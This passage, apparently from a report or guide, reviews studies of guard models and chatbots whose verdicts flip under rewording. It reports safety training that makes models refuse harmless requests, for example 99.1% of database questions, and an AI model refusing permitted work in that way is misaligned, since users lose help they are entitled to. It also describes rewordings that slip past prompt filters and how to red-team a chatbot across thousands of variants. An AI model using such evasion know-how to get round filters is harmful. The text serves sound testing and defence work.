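| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9%, 9.1% | 79.7%, 65.4% | 1.5%, 2.3% |
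| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4%, 15.2% | 67.4%, 46.8% | 4.3%, 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8%, 15.7% | 59.4%, 35.7% | 1.1%, 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0%, 6.5% | 63.6%, 33.8% | 0.8%, 3.6% |

The first column overstates how well the repair worked. It is essentially an unweighted average of the rates for the three confidence groups, so a group of a few dozen responses could count as much as one of 1,500. For Llama Guard 8B, the three rates after training average 27.8%, but the paper reports 24.7%.

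This average can also fall without any verdict changing, which is a bigger problem. Pinneri and Louizos also tried a standard adjustment that makes a guard less confident but leaves every score on the same side of 0.5. It cut ShieldGemma 9B's average from 29.8% to 1.1% only by moving responses from one confidence group to another.

The columns split at 0.5 don't have this flaw, and they show a smaller improvement. Unsafe verdicts flipped less often for all six guards, though for Llama Guard 8B the rate fell only from 59.1% to 50.0%. But safe verdicts flipped more often for five of the six. Safe verdicts were probably far more common, so the total number of flips may have risen for some guards.

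The researchers tested whether the repair covered wordings unlike those in training by rewriting responses in four new styles: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate. The flip rate for confidently unsafe responses fell for every guard, for example from 58.3% to 37.0% for Llama Guard 8B. This is good evidence that the guards learned more than particular paraphrases. But for confidently safe responses, the rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for Llama Guard 1B and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. A chatbot using these guards could therefore block more harmless answers because of their style.

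Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, because the training target comes from the guard's own scores. After training, both ShieldGemma models changed their verdicts much less often, but they still misjudged just over half of the responses in the human-labeled test.

### Repairs that make a model refuse too much

Safety training can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, the March 2026 study in which researchers safety-trained their own models, uses the term "refusal triggers" for the features of a request that cause this. For example, a request for help with a burglary might mention ordinary details such as an office and a filing cabinet. Training associates refusal with the whole request, so the model may also learn to refuse questions about filing cabinets.

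To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful purpose from training requests and keep the rest. One of the resulting requests was about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless request at three levels. Level 1 rewrites kept all the content but used different words. Level 2 rewrites could drop one element, such as the word "legally". Level 3 rewrites could drop any number of elements, which in this example left a general question about obtaining documents from an office.

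The table shows how often two models refused these harmless requests before and after safety training. One was a version of Llama 3 with most refusals removed, and the other was an ordinary Llama 2 chat model. Training put a fifth of the weight on refusing harmful requests and the rest on answering harmless ones.

| Harmless request | Llama 3: refused before and after | Llama 2: refused before and after |
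|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose removed | 3.6%, 71.4% | 22.2%, 66.9% |
| Level 1: same content, new words | 3.2%, 70.6% | 16.6%, 66.1% |
| Level 2: one element may be missing | 3.2%, 64.3% | 14.9%, 62.3% |
| Level 3: any elements may be missing | 2.0%, 45.4% | 3.2%, 31.7% |

After training, changing only the wording of a request barely affected how often the models refused it. Refusals fell mainly when the rewriting removed content, so they depended more on a request's subject than on its exact phrasing. This is encouraging for making refusals survive a paraphrase, but these models refused the wrong requests. Part of Llama 2's decline did not come from the training, since the model already refused fewer of the level 3 requests beforehand.

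The researchers' remedy was to put the harmless versions into the training data, each with a helpful answer. The model then sees an acceptable request about a filing cabinet alongside the unacceptable one, and has to tell them apart by their purpose. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca. These are the results for Llama 3 on everyday requests and on a separate set of harmful ones:

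| Harmless examples used in safety training | Everyday requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general instructions | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Examples rewritten at level 2 | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Examples rewritten at level 3 | 60.3% | 4.2% |

A few hundred harmless examples that closely matched the harmful ones limited over-refusal far more than 22,000 general examples did. The gain was even larger on questions about databases, where refusals fell from 99.1% to 5.4%. The researchers suggest that database commands such as "drop" and "inject" sound dangerous out of context, and that the matched examples helped the model distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones. Loosely matched examples lost most of the benefit, so the match has to be close.

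With the remedy, the model let through 8.0% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% without it. It also still refused everyday requests about four times as often as it had before any safety training, and it refused 59% of a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The study counted refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases, so a harmful request counted as let through may have received a useless answer. The harmful test requests came from different collections than the training examples, which shows that the refusals extended beyond those examples, but the study didn't test paraphrases of any one harmful request.

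Consistency training brings together the scores of texts that mean the same thing, while matched examples separate requests that look alike but differ in meaning. A guard repaired only with consistency training could consistently block harmless text, and one repaired only with matched examples may not refuse every paraphrase of a harmful request.

### Measuring two filters separately and together

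A company can also add a check that depends less on the user's wording, such as ChatGPT's filter for finished pictures. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows how much this filter adds to the one that checks the prompt.

OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and let the model generate pictures from them. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which pictures broke its rules. It then measured how many of those pictures each filter would have stopped on its own. OpenAI could not have compared the filters on the same pictures if it had run them in sequence, because the image filter would have checked only pictures whose prompts had passed the prompt filter.

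| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Stopped by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Stopped by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Stopped by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

In instant mode, the prompt filter would have let through the requests behind 156 forbidden pictures, and the image filter would have stopped 129 of those pictures (83%). In thinking mode, the image filter would have stopped 184 of 242 such pictures (76%). So when a rewording gets past the prompt filter, the image filter would usually stop the resulting picture, at least if the rewording behaves like the prompts in this test.

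Two filters help most when they make different mistakes. If the filters in instant mode had missed pictures independently, about 2.9% of pictures would have got past both (12.7% × 22.8%). The actual figure was 3.9%, so their mistakes overlapped only a little. In thinking mode, the expected figure was 12.0% and the actual figure was 12.5%.

Thinking mode's extra training led it to produce far fewer forbidden pictures before filtering, 6.7% compared with 22.0%, although it looks less safe in the bottom row. Both filters did worse on the forbidden pictures it did produce, possibly because these were harder to recognise. About 99% of the pictures in each mode were either harmless or stopped.

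The later card for Images 2.5 reports only how often an unsafe picture got past the filters overall. This happened for 1.09% of the hostile prompts with one new model, as mentioned earlier, 1.41% with the other, and 1.64% with Images 2.0. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. Without separate results for each filter, readers can't tell whether the prompt filter has become less sensitive to wording. They also can't compare the two cards directly. In the April test, 0.87% of the instant-mode pictures from Images 2.0 were forbidden and escaped both filters, about half the rate that the later test found for the same product.

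Neither card reports how often a paraphrase changes a filter's decision, or how many harmless requests the filters block. A system that blocked every request would get a perfect safety score on both tests.

### Holding back a release

Companies can also delay a product until its filters are good enough. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the risk of misuse depends both on developers' safeguards and on how they test them.

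The statement doesn't say which tests the classifiers failed, so it isn't evidence that the classifiers were sensitive to wording. They may have missed harmful requests however they were worded, or blocked too many harmless ones. But the pause gives Anthropic time to test a repair on many rewordings before the public can use the models.

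## How to test a chatbot across phrasings, languages and spacing

A team that tests its chatbot on thousands of variants can't write a model answer for each one. Metamorphic testing removes the need for model answers by comparing the system's answers with each other. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, often none, and checks whether the output matches that expectation. If the shop's assistant promises a refund for one wording of a question and denies it for another, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without having seen the returns policy.

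A full test sends thousands of automated requests, so a team should run it only on its own system or one it has permission to test.

### From route finding to refusals

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for ordinary programs. One example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. On a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so the tester can swap the two ends and compare the results.

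*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language-processing software with a method and tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the output. When the researchers swapped place names in tweets about airlines, three commercial services changed their classification of a tweet as positive or negative in 7.0%, 14.8% and 20.8% of cases. CheckList's directional tests change the input in a way that should move the output in a particular direction. For the refund assistant, rewording the question about headphones bought 45 days ago is an invariance test. Changing 45 days to 25 is a directional test, because the answer should change from no to yes.

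An assistant that gives the same wrong answer to every wording passes an invariance test. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 561,267 tests on three language models, using 36 kinds of change. The models broke the expected relationship between answers in 18% of tests. In about 27%, the answers were consistent but the answer to the original input was wrong. In another 11%, the original answer was right, so only the changed input exposed a problem. The shop's team can check answers against its written returns policy as well as against each other.

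A model that should refuse a request in one form should refuse it in every form. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) starts with 440 unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 topics, and adds 20 altered versions of each, 8,800 in all. The alterations listed in *PsychoSafe* (2026) include slang, dialect, misspellings and translations into Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, simplified Chinese and French. Others add persuasion, which changes the context as well as the wording, so a team that borrows this design should report those results separately. The team also needs harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

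### Defining the failure and choosing the questions

The team should write down what counts as a failure before anyone sees an answer. For the shop, a failure could be any answer that states or implies that a customer will get a refund on something bought more than 30 days ago. The team also has to decide beforehand whether to count borderline cases, such as "you may be eligible", an offer to ask a manager, or a reply that makes no sense.

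Settling these cases after labelling has begun can change the result. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, a study of judge models, Bin Safi (2026) measured the effect of such late decisions. The share of the same 900 responses that did not count as refusals rose from 42.3% to 58.7%. One of the decisions concerned answers that explained how to prevent a crime when the user had asked how to commit it.

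Next, the team collects seeds, the original questions it will turn into variants. Good sources are customer complaints, chat logs with personal details removed, and earlier incidents. Each seed needs a harmless counterpart, a similar question that the assistant should answer differently. For the question about 45 days, the counterpart is the same question about 25 days. For a safety test, it is a harmless request that resembles the harmful one.

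Without harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts, a team can't tell a careful system from one that refuses too much. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). On one set of prompts, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless ones and complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless ones and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones.

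### Writing variants that keep the meaning

The team then writes variants to test phrasing, language and spacing. The phrasings should sound like real customers, and the languages should be ones customers use. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that paraphrases that caused wrong answers were about as long and grammatically complex as those that didn't, so choosing only long or convoluted wordings would be a poor way to look for failures.

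Fluent readers of the language should compare every new text with its seed and decide whether a competent member of staff would treat the two the same way. Cho and colleagues manually checked a sample of the violations from their tests and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise.

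Repeating the test doesn't remove these false alarms, because a question whose meaning has changed will keep getting a different answer from the original. Cho and colleagues ran failing tests ten times in total, and 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty change recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real faults.

Software can do some of the screening. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model write and check paraphrases, and used a second model to test whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs that passed and agreed that 92% to 98% asked exactly the same thing, depending on the question set. That is good enough for estimating averages, but a test that looks for the worst variant could easily pick out one of the few bad paraphrases.

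### Twelve thousand calls

The shop's team might plan its test like this:

| Part of the test | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds, all about returns after the 30-day limit | 20 | 20 questions |
| Phrasings of each seed, including the original | 5 | 100 texts |
| Languages | 4 | 400 texts |
| Spacings | 3 | 1,200 prompts |
| Repeats of each prompt | 10 | 12,000 calls |

At one second and one cent per call, the run would take 3 hours 20 minutes and cost $120. Testing the counterparts in the same way would double both figures. Software can add the spacing changes, so people need to read only the 400 texts, but these human checks will probably still cost more than the calls. Chinese and Japanese normally have no spaces between words, so they would need different spacing changes.

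Because the design includes every combination, the team can examine each axis separately. It can compare the four languages on 3,000 calls each, with the same questions, phrasings and spacings in every language. It can also find a fault that appears only with one phrasing in one language, using the 600 calls for that pair.

Each call should start a new conversation and go through the whole product, including the filters and the shop's own instructions. The team should shuffle the calls and spread them over several days, so that a filter failure on one day doesn't look like a language effect.

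### Judging the answers

Few teams can read 12,000 answers, so a model usually has to judge them. Its reliability depends on what it has to recognise. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label the same responses. Across the tested models, the two judges' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990), but their harmful-compliance rates were only weakly correlated (r = 0.356). This may be partly because many of the models had harmful-compliance rates close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate. Relying on a single judge would still be misleading, because on one test, one judge found harmful compliance in 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to harmful prompts and the other found it in 1.12%, about ten times as many.

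Small judge models can miss most of the harmful answers. Bin Safi gave eight judges the same 900 responses to prompts meant to get past safeguards, and asked them to label each response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B found no compliance, while the study's reference judge found 128 cases. The two judges still agreed on 78% of the responses, because most were refusals, which are easier to recognise.

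The more than twentyfold gap is between the judges that reported the least and the most compliance. On the first set, the three small models reported about a seventeenth, a tenth and two-fifths as much compliance as the reference judge. The reference judge probably did not overcount, since human annotators found more compliance than it did, though in a small sample and with slightly different labels. Bin Safi tested general-purpose models that gave one-word verdicts, so the result may not apply to judges trained for safety work.

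The small judges had mostly labelled harmful answers as evasive, and a count of each label would have shown this. If a judge labels 180 answers as evasive and none as compliant, its labels need checking by hand.

A team can also measure its judge's errors and correct for them. Suppose the judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers. If the true failure rate is r, the measured rate m will be:

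m = s · r + f · (1 − r)

Solving for r gives:

r = (m − f) / (s − f)

If the judge catches 80% of false promises, wrongly flags 1% of correct answers and reports a failure rate of 3%, the true rate is about 2.5%. If it reports 1% or less, false alarms could account for everything it found. To estimate the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate, people have to label some of the answers it passed as well as those it flagged. Real failures may be rare, so the team can add known false promises to the sample. The team should estimate both rates separately for each language, because judges can be less accurate outside English.

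### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of what earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 versions of the instructions. On a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by the probability it gave each answer option, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model read the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a deviation across 12 results and may be a misprint for 1.7.)

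In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight open models to sort news articles into four categories and reply in JSON, a strict data format. With the original instructions, 94.7% of Llama-3-8B's replies contained valid JSON, but with one paraphrase only 14.8% did. The category usually stayed the same, so a program that accepted only valid JSON would have wrongly recorded a large drop in accuracy. The researchers also cut replies off at 150 tokens, which may have caused some of the format failures.

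Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of the six sets, under all 12 versions of the instructions. At least one version changed whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of the hardest science questions. Hua and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the instructions barely matter, which is reasonable for average scores but not for a customer who asks one question.

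Faghih and colleagues found the same contrast when they paraphrased the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 79.2% of a set of maths problems in their original wording and 78.3% on average across all wordings, but its results differed between wordings for 11.8% of the problems. Both studies collected one answer per prompt with random sampling switched off. Larsen's repeated runs, described earlier, produced some changes even at that setting, so chance probably explains part of these figures.

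In *JudgeSense* (2026), Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang reply to Hua and colleagues by asking how much the judges themselves depend on wording. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two equivalent sets of instructions, and sent each set twice. On all four tasks, the judges' answers agreed less often between the two wordings than between identical repeats. The gap was 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from one to five, 5.7 for deciding whether a statement was true, and 3.4 and 4.5 for the two tasks that involved choosing the better of two texts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller test, two equivalent judge prompts led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 comparisons. Using a judge model therefore removes one source of error but adds another, which is usually smaller if the judge has a clear yes-or-no question to answer.

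None of these experiments measured refusals, but the same problem can arise when measuring them. A program that detects refusals by searching for "I can't help with that" will miss a refusal in Spanish and count it as compliance. The team should keep every answer in full so it can rescore surprising results by another method.

### Separating chance from wording

Ten repeats per prompt let the team estimate how much the answers vary when the text stays the same. If every variant of a question had a 10% failure rate, about 35% of variants would still have no failures in ten repeats, and about 1.3% would have four or more. With 60 variants per seed, there would be a 54% chance that at least one failed four or more times by luck alone.

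The spread of the failure counts across variants shows whether wording matters. With 10 runs per variant and a 10% failure rate for every variant, the variance of the counts would be about 0.9 (10 × 0.1 × 0.9). If half the variants failed 20% of the time and the other half never did, the average would still be 10%, but the variance would be 1.8. Across 60 variants, chance alone would very rarely double the variance.

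The team can also split the ten repeats into two groups of five and check whether the same variants do badly in both. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) ran a similar check after adding irrelevant text to questions and measuring how each question's results changed. The correlation between random halves of the data ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 across models and tests. For GPT-5.5 it was 0.62 on one test and 0.35 on another, so some of the changes were repeatable and some were noise.

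Subtracting the noise can mislead when there is a lot of it. In *JudgeSense*, a small Llama 3 judge agreed with itself 100% of the time on identical prompts and 66.8% across wordings, a gap of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 67.0% and 61.6%, a gap of 5.4 points. The smaller gap makes DeepSeek look far less sensitive to wording, but only because its verdicts already varied on identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the gap when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on identical prompts. A team testing a chatbot should likewise report both figures, not just the difference.

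A variant that looks bad after ten repeats needs a fresh test, because picking the worst of 60 results favours variants that failed more often by chance. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested suspected faults by making 20 altered versions of each prompt and collecting 100 responses to each. The shop's team could send each of its few worst variants 100 more times and report only the new results.

### Average, worst-variant and any-variant rates

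The average failure rate is the share of all calls that fail. The worst-variant rate is the failure rate of the worst variant of each question, and the any-variant rate is the share of questions for which at least one variant fails. This invented example uses three of the shop's seeds, in one language and with normal spacing:

| Late-return question | Failures in ten repeats of each phrasing | Average rate | Worst-variant rate | Any failure? |
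|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | 0, 0, 1, 0, 6 | 14% | 60% | Yes |
| Kettle | 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 14% | 20% | Yes |
| Lamp | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | No |
| All three | 14 in 150 calls | 9.3% | 26.7% (mean) | 67% |

The headphone and kettle questions have the same average failure rate but probably need different fixes. One phrasing causes nearly all the headphone failures, while the kettle question fails occasionally however the customer words it. Reporting only the any-variant rate would make them look equally bad. That rate also rises with the number of variants and repeats, as the label flip rate does for guard models, so the team needs to report how many of each it used.

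Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as in the paraphrase experiments. In an experiment with *perturber*, swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but left each model's accuracy almost the same. The tool scored answers by their probabilities, so Hua and colleagues' objection may apply to some of those changes.

Although the test makes 12,000 calls, it covers only 20 questions. If two of them always fail and the other 18 never do, the average failure rate is 10%, and treating every call as independent gives a 95% interval of about 9.5% to 10.5%. That interval would be reasonable for these 20 questions but too narrow for refund questions in general. If the 20 are a random sample of what customers ask, two failures are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 1% to 32%. Bellibatlu and colleagues account for this by resampling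 whole items instead of single verdicts, and the shop's team could likewise resample whole seeds. Adding seeds would narrow this interval much more than adding repeats.

### What zero failures can rule out

A run with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100. A two-sided 95% interval extends up to the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

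(1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 3.6%

An assistant that makes a false promise one time in 28 could therefore pass 100 trials without a failure. Some reports use a one-sided limit, which leaves the whole 5% at the upper end and gives 3.0%. The upper limits for other numbers of trials are:

| Trials without a failure | Where this arises in the refund test | Highest rate in the 95% interval |
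|---|---|---|
| 10 | One prompt | 31% |
| 100 | One prompt in a follow-up test | 3.6% |
| 600 | All variants of one seed | 0.6% |
| 12,000 | The whole test | 0.03% |

The larger totals apply to the average failure rate across the prompts in the test. If a seed produces no failures in 600 calls, its average failure rate is probably below 0.6%, but ten repeats of one variant can't rule out a high rate for that variant. The limits also assume independent trials, which is another reason to spread the calls over several days. Estimating failures over far more attempts requires a statistical model like those described earlier.

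### Repairing and retesting on held-back variants

Before the repair starts, someone outside the repair team should set some of the prompts aside. In the refund test, that person could hold back five of the 20 seeds, two of the five phrasings, one of the four languages and one of the three spacings. The repair team would then see only the 270 prompts that contain none of these (15 × 3 × 3 × 2), and the other 930 and their results would stay hidden.

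After the repair, the team runs all 1,200 prompts and their counterparts again. These invented results show how three repairs might differ:

| Failure | Before repair | Blocks the known wordings | Denies every refund | Applies the 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False promises, 270 prompts the team saw | 12% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| False promises, 930 held-back prompts | 12% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Valid refunds denied, counterparts | 2% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

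The held-back prompts and the counterparts reveal the problems with blocking the known wordings and with denying every refund, the two repairs that look best on the prompts the repair team saw. The held-back prompts can also show how widely a repair works. If it works for new phrasings in the languages the team saw but fails in the fourth, the team knows where to look next.

Held-back prompts are useful for this purpose only once. After the repair team reads the failures, it may fit its next change to those prompts, so the next retest needs new ones. The old prompts are still worth running after every update to the model, the filters or the shop's instructions, in case the fault comes back.

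### What to log and how to report a fault

A good log lets someone else repeat the test and score the answers again. For each call, the team should record:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact characters sent | Copying can remove a doubled space or alter punctuation |
| The seed, phrasing, language, spacing and repeat number | The analysis depends on these labels |
| The time, account and region | Hidden conditions may differ between calls |
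| The model version, temperature, instructions and source documents | Any of these may change between test and retest |
| Filter decisions and error messages | They distinguish a refusal from a block, and show when a filter was down |
| The full answer | The team may need to judge it again |
| The judge's version, instructions and verdicts | A different judge may give a different rate |

Bin Safi proposes reporting eight things with published results, including the judge's exact instructions, the count of each label, how often the judge gives the same answer different labels, where the requests came from and whether people checked the labels. Bin Safi also asks for the rate of compliance alongside the rate of non-refusal, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still give no harmful help.

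Someone outside the company can't supply all of this, but they can supply much of what Mindgard's July post left out. A useful report includes the exact prompt and answer, the product, any model name shown on screen, and the date, time and time zone. It also includes how many times the finder sent each version, including the original wording, and how many of those attempts produced the failure. Finally, it gives the reason the answer counts as a failure, citing the company's own policy if possible.

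Someone who finds a fault should stop testing once it is clear and report it privately to the company's security or safety address. If the fault is dangerous, they should include every variant that worked and write new ones to test the fix. Any public account can describe the type of change, the counts and the company's response without printing a prompt that still works. The company should have a person read the report and tell the finder when a fix is ready to test.
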